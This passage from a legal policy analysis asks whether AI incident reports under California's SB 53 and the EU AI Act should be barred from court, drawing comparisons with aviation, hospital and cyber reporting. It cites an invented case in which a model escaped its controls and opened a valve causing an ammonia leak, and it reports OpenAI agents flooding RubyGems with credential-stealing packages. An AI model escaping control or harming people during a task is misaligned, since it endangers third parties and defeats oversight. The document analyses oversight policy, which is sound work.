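|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit report | Outside auditor | Proof that the developer had been warned | Hearsay, if offered to prove that the findings are true |
| Published summary of the audit | Developer | Proof of anything it accepts | May be vague |
| Auditor's working papers | Outside auditor | Leads for questioning witnesses | Developer may have forbidden copies |
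| Federal assessment report, if the bill passes | Licensed verifier | Proof of a warning about inadequate safeguards | Hearsay, as with the Illinois report |
| Reply to a federal assessment, if the bill passes | Developer | Proof of what it knew and promised | Possible trade secrets |

The bill would make verifiers immune from most lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed, but the immunity would not excuse them from testifying in a lawsuit against the developer. Both the verifier and the developer would have to keep the assessment and its supporting material for five years, so subpoenaing the verifier would be more useful than subpoenaing an Illinois auditor.

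### The European Union

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. A serious incident can be a death, serious harm to someone's health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of certain fundamental rights.

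Developers can follow the EU's voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The code gives them two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for serious harm to health. They must update the report while the incident continues and send a final version within 60 days of resolving it.

The code also calls for much more than California's four items. A company has to describe the chain of events, its analysis of the root cause, its response, and any related patterns it has noticed, such as near misses. That report would be more useful to an American plaintiff than the "short and plain statement" sent to Cal OES.

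Such a file will not exist for every American accident, because the AI Act generally applies to models on the European market and largely leaves out testing before release. Larkfield probably would not have had to report to Brussels about its unreleased model, but it might have to report about a model it sold in Europe.

#### What Article 78 protects

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and others involved in applying the Act to keep the information they obtain confidential. It protects, in particular, trade secrets, source code, investigations and security interests. People in the EU can request the Commission's documents under a separate regulation, but the Commission can refuse to protect commercial interests or an investigation.

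The duty in Article 78 covers information that people obtain in carrying out their tasks under the act, and a company does not obtain its own incident report that way. A developer might still argue that the article also stops it from handing over its own copy, because the duty extends to "any other natural or legal person involved in the application" of the act. Unlike the American cyber law, the article contains no rule about evidence in court.

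#### Can an American litigant get the Brussels file?

A litigant can probably obtain a frontier developer's incident reports and safety disclosures if the developer is a party to the lawsuit in the United States. American courts can order a party to produce documents under its control wherever it keeps them, and most leading frontier developers are American companies that keep their records in the United States.

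Foreign secrecy rules do not automatically prevent U.S. courts from ordering companies to produce documents. In *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale v. U.S. District Court* (1987), people hurt in a plane crash in Iowa sought documents from the French manufacturers, but French law made it a crime to provide them. The U.S. Supreme Court held that American judges could still order production after weighing factors such as the importance of the documents, where they originated, whether the plaintiffs could get the information another way, and the interests of both countries.

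The developer's best precedent comes from cartel cases. In *In re Rubber Chemicals Antitrust Litigation* (2007), a federal judge in Northern California refused to make a company produce its communications with the European Commission. The Commission had objected that disclosure would discourage companies from confessing to cartels in return for lighter fines. But in an earlier vitamin price-fixing case, a federal court in Washington, D.C., ordered companies to produce what they had submitted to foreign regulators.

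An AI developer's position is weaker than the rubber company's because Article 55 makes incident reports compulsory, whereas cartel confessions are voluntary. A judge may still take a formal objection from the Commission seriously, particularly during an investigation.

A plaintiff can reduce the risk by also requesting the company's own logs, engineers' timeline and root cause analysis. Sending copies to Brussels does not make these originals confidential. If the judge refuses to order production of the official submission, the plaintiff may already have most of its contents.

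#### Lawsuits in Europe

European claimants have traditionally had much less access to an opponent's documents than American claimants. The EU's new Product Liability Directive will increase that access for people hurt by defective products, which now expressly include software. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026.

Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can have the court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and the judge can protect trade secrets. If the defendant does not comply, the court presumes under Article 10 that the product was defective unless the defendant proves otherwise. An American judge can impose a similar penalty for refusing discovery but usually has more discretion.

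Article 78 does not prevent a European judge from ordering a developer to disclose its own copy of a serious-incident report under these rules. But the directive compensates only individuals, not companies, and does not cover property used only for professional purposes, so Hugging Face could not have used it to sue OpenAI.

A European claimant may also be able to use American discovery. A federal statute, 28 U.S.C. § 1782, allows a U.S. district court to order a person or company in its district to provide evidence for a foreign proceeding. A claimant in Paris could ask a federal judge in San Francisco to order a developer there to produce its incident reports.

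The judge can refuse the request. In *Intel v. Advanced Micro Devices* (2004), AMD wanted documents from an American lawsuit to support its complaint about Intel to the European Commission. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the statute allowed judges to order disclosure but did not require it, and that they should consider whether the foreign body would welcome the help. The Commission had said it did not want the documents, and the lower court later denied AMD's request. A European court that was already ordering disclosure under Article 9 might be more receptive.

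## Whether keeping reports out of court brings more reporting

Barring incident reports from court would probably make some of them franker, but there is little evidence that it would increase their number. In aviation, reports multiplied after lawmakers shielded the people who filed them from punishment. But a frontier developer already has a duty to file, and it has more to fear from a lawsuit than from losing a license. When regulators did not hear about AI incidents in 2026, the reason also seems to have been unclear definitions more than lawsuits.

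### The arguments for and against a bar

The Legislature found that timely reports let the government "monitor, assess, and respond" to emerging risks, according to the text in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025). Supporters of keeping reports out of court can argue that lawsuits undermine this purpose. A developer that expects a jury to read its report has reason to file on the last permitted day and include only the four required items. In the invented ammonia leak, Cal OES would then not have received the sentence in Larkfield's report about the model's escape on February 11.

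SB 53's penalty of up to $1 million does little to prevent thin reports, because a short, accurate report that covers the four items complies with the law. The penalty is also small compared with what a jury can award, as the Tesla verdict showed.

Liability could also discourage companies from looking for problems. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues list legal liability among the obstacles to reporting and warn that a duty to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. They propose safe harbors, which protect a company from liability if it meets certain conditions, along with sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting.

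Opponents of a bar can reply that the developer holds nearly all the evidence. Maria Duarte, the injured warehouse worker, has no other easy way to learn of the February escape. Lawsuits also give companies a reason to prevent accidents. Stein and Harris (2025), in *California Governor’s Report Sidesteps AI Liability*, argue that injured people should be able to hold AI companies accountable, as they can companies in other industries.

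Hiding an incident is risky for a company even without a large fine. Employees who assess safety risks can sue if the company retaliates against them for reporting the incident, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). A jury that learned of a cover-up might also punish the company more heavily than it would have for the accident.

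People disagree about whether fear of lawsuits is what stops companies from reporting, and whether a rule keeping reports out of court would cover the documents that worry them.

### What lawyers tell hacked companies to write down

The most direct evidence comes from cyberattacks. Woods, Böhme and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons Lost*, interviewed 69 people, including 28 lawyers, 20 investigators who respond to attacks and 16 people in insurance. Most of the lawyers discouraged investigators from writing formal reports. "If I know there's likely to be litigation, we don't produce a report," one said.

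The 2020 order that made Capital One hand over its investigators' report seems to have changed what lawyers advise. One lawyer estimated that clients received written reports about 75% of the time before the order and no more than 25% of the time afterwards. An investigator said lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases.

Some company reports leave out what a regulator would want to know. Most lawyers preferred to receive security recommendations orally or in slides, so that plaintiffs could not use them as a "road map." One investigator described a long argument over whether a report could say "the server was vulnerable."

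Lawyers disagreed about how to deal with regulators. Some shared information only by phone, while others thought a written report would persuade a regulator that the company was taking the attack seriously. One regulator had mostly stopped asking whether a report existed. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods conclude in a related article, *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, that these practices substantially impair companies' ability to learn from attacks.

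This is good evidence that the risk of disclosure changes what companies write, even though few cyberattacks lead to lawsuits. It is weaker evidence of the harm that follows. Woods and colleagues did not measure the effect on security, partly because their interviewees had an interest in not blaming their own professions. They also did not track how many people declined to take part. Most lawyers thought clients were just as likely to act on oral advice, though a sizable minority disagreed.

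The companies in the study could choose whether to write an investigation report. SB 53 requires an incident report, so a developer's lawyers can shorten it but cannot lawfully prevent it.

The interviews also suggest that keeping only the incident report out of court would achieve little. Lawyers worried most about investigators' findings, emails and chat messages, all of which Duarte could still demand. Larkfield's lawyers would therefore still have the same reason to tell engineers not to write things down.

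Kolt and colleagues' concern about testing gets limited support. Some lawyers thought weak confidentiality might deter companies from checking their security before an attack, but most said the importance of security usually outweighed this fear.

### Aviation and the protection of individuals

NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation since 1976. Pilots had distrusted an earlier version run by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which could punish them. A pilot who breaks a rule by mistake and reports it to NASA within 10 days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, and NASA removes names before sharing reports. The system receives about 100,000 reports in a typical year.

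NASA's reporting system for pilots does not protect people who report accidents or crimes. A leak that injured two workers is closer to an accident than to the mistakes and near misses that pilots report, so a similar system would probably not help Larkfield. It could have covered the February escape, in which nobody was hurt.

In 2001, Denmark made reporting compulsory for air traffic controllers, kept the reports strictly confidential, and gave immunity to controllers who reported within 72 hours, except in cases such as accidents and sabotage. Failing to report became punishable. Controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before, according to Peter Majgaard Nørbjerg of Naviair, the Danish air traffic service. Reports of aircraft getting too close to each other rose from 15 to between 40 and 50.

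The Danish system is a useful comparison because it combined protection with a duty to report, as SB 53 would if it barred the use of reports in court. But several things changed at once in Denmark, so the figures do not show how much each affected reporting. The Danish law also protected individual air traffic controllers from punishment, while a bar in SB 53 would protect companies from damages.

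AI developers are harder to keep anonymous than pilots. NASA can hide one pilot among thousands, but anyone following the news could guess which of a handful of companies had lost control of a model. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that readers may be able to infer who filed a report.

The small number of developers also makes a bar on using reports in court hard to evaluate. If Cal OES received three reports one year and six the next, nobody could tell whether the bar, a new model or chance had caused the increase. Officials would have to judge instead whether the reports had become more detailed.

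### Hospitals

Hospital studies suggest that lawsuits are only one reason people do not report errors. In 2012, the inspector general of the U.S. Department of Health and Human Services compared hospitals' internal incident reports with patients' records and found that the reports covered about 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients. According to hospital administrators, staff had not recognized another 61% as reportable and had missed the remaining 25% even though they usually reported events of that kind.

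Thomas Gallagher and colleagues (2006) surveyed 2,637 doctors in the United States and in Canada, where malpractice suits are less common. Canadian doctors were somewhat more likely to support telling patients about serious errors, but attitudes were similar overall, and doctors' estimates of the chance of a lawsuit did not predict whether they supported disclosure. The survey measured opinions about talking to patients, so it is weak evidence of what doctors would put in a report to the government.

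Openness does not always bring more lawsuits. The University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about errors and offering compensation when it was at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that new claims then fell from about 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient encounters. But claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, and the hospital offered compensation, which an AI developer filing an incident report does not have to do.

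The Patient Safety Act gives hospitals much stronger protection than a rule that keeps a single report out of court, but its effect on reporting is hard to measure. In 2019, fourteen years after Congress passed the act, the same inspector general found that 59% of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organization. Nearly all of those hospitals found it valuable, and 80% said its feedback had helped prevent harm. But these hospitals had chosen the service, and the survey did not show how much they would have reported without the act.

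### Companies that report without a bar

Carmakers' crash reports are a closer comparison with SB 53, because the government expects to receive thousands of them a year even though no special rule keeps them from a jury. The crashes that companies must report are fairly easy to identify, and the penalties for failing to report one accumulate daily, so the government can get many reports without barring them from evidence.

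Getting complete reports is harder. In October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. The robotaxi then dragged her about 20 feet, which Cruise left out of its reports to the federal safety regulator. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay the regulator $1.5 million and admitted to prosecutors that it had filed a false report.

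Barring its reports from court might not have made Cruise more candid. The company also had regulators and bad publicity to worry about, and California suspended its driverless permits within weeks of the crash. A developer whose model escaped would have similar worries, which a rule of evidence would not remove.

### AI incidents that regulators did not hear about

According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, OpenAI told the European Commission's AI Office about the Hugging Face attack but not about an earlier incident in May 2026, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages. Some of these packages tried to steal users' passwords or other credentials. OpenAI has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

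LawAI, a legal research institute, suggests that uncertainty about the law may be part of the reason. The EU's definition of a serious incident covers harm to property, which may mean only physical property. The Commission interprets the rules to include serious cybersecurity breaches, but that interpretation is not binding. It is also unclear how far the reporting duty extends to models that a company uses only internally.

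The European Commission has made clear that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. OpenAI still did not report the RubyGems incident. That is only one company's decision, though, and the Commission's statement is a much weaker reassurance than a bar on using the report in court.

OpenAI adopted its broader disclosure policy in September, while several states were investigating the company. The threat of legal action therefore did not stop OpenAI from adopting the policy, although Hugging Face had already exposed the attack.

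California's problem in 2026 was similar to Europe's, since the state did not think SB 53 required a report of the Hugging Face attack. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) had advised the state to begin with a narrow definition and widen it as officials learned more. They warned that compliance can be low even when reporting is mandatory, as with vaccine reactions, and said that safe harbors or other incentives may help. Their chapter on reporting does not discuss whether reports should be usable in court.

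Ziosi and colleagues concluded in November 2026 that California still needs to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. LawAI has proposed some ways to do this. Developers would have to report near misses, as well as a model's escape from their controls or an autonomous cyberattack even if nobody was hurt. They would also have to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they could not avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them. LawAI's proposed amendments do not include a bar on using the reports as evidence in court.

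Wider reporting rules would require developers to report early warnings such as the February escape, so the argument over barring reports from court would matter more. Developers would have more reason to ask for protection, and plaintiffs would lose more if developers got it.

### Designs between a full bar and none

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that researchers have proposed reporting systems with different and even conflicting designs. Existing laws and research suggest several compromises that California could consider.

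One option is to bar the report but not the facts, as the laws on utility accidents and cyberattacks do. Duarte could not use Larkfield's own explanation as evidence but could still use the logs and the engineers' testimony. Larkfield's lawyers would worry as much as before about the company's internal investigation.

Schwarcz and colleagues propose both more protection and more required disclosure. Materials from an investigation would stay confidential, whether or not lawyers were involved, but companies would have to disclose specific evidence and analysis. Their proposal concerns cyberattacks, but an AI version could require Larkfield to hand over its logs, its filter settings and a list of earlier escapes. Duarte would then learn about February 11 without having to guess that she should ask about it. But she might never see an important document if the Legislature forgot to include it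 in the required disclosures.

A rule could keep only a report's opinions out of court. Federal rules on air accidents separate investigators' facts from the agency's conclusions. A similar rule for Larkfield's report would exclude the opinion that a technician had set the filter wrongly, but admit the statements that the model opened the valve and that it had escaped in February. This might encourage engineers to speculate about causes, which would help regulators. But it would not make Larkfield more willing to mention the February escape, the fact that would hurt it most.

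A law could bar private plaintiffs from using the reports in court but let the government use them, as Congress did with hospitals' reports about medical devices. Under such a rule, Duarte could not use Larkfield's report, but the Attorney General could use it to seek penalties under SB 53 or to bring a case like the one against OpenAI. One objection is that the state would have evidence that it denied to the people who were hurt. Developers also might not become much more candid if they fear the Attorney General as much as they fear private plaintiffs.

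**Protecting only prompt reports.** Both aviation systems protect only reports filed by a deadline, and LawAI mentions an aviation-style safe harbor from sanctions as an option for the EU. Larkfield reported seven days after learning of the leak, so its report would be protected under a 15-day limit like SB 53's but not under the 48-hour limit that California's expert panel recommended, according to CalMatters. With only two days, though, engineers might not have found the February escape in their logs. The Legislature could solve this by also protecting updates that a company files within, say, a month.

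The table shows which statements Duarte could take from Larkfield's report and put before a jury under each design. Under every design, she could try to prove the same facts with other evidence.

| Design | Model opened the valve | Technician set the filter wrongly | Model escaped in February | Could the state use the report in its own case? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bar, as now | Probably | Probably | Probably | Yes |
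| Bar the report, not the facts | No | No | No | Yes under the utility model, no under the cyber model |
| Bar opinions only | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, with the same limit if the bar covers state cases |
| Bar private use | No | No | No | Yes |
| Protect reports filed within 15 days | No | No | No | Depends on the wording |
| Protect reports filed within 48 hours | Probably | Probably | Probably | Yes |

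Any of these designs could deny protection to a company that knowingly files a false report, as the medical device law does. To protect Cal OES from incomplete reports, the exception would also have to cover a company that deliberately leaves out important facts. Otherwise, Larkfield could omit the February escape and still keep the report from the jury.

The state could also rely less on what companies choose to tell it. LawAI wants Cal OES to have the power to compel records and testimony, examine the systems involved and publish its findings, and it wants developers to preserve evidence for five years. Woods and colleagues raise the possibility of government-funded investigations like those of the National Transportation Safety Board. The federal government tried something similar with the Cyber Safety Review Board, which began work in 2022 without the power to issue subpoenas. The Department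 of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025, while they were investigating break-ins by Chinese hackers at American phone companies.
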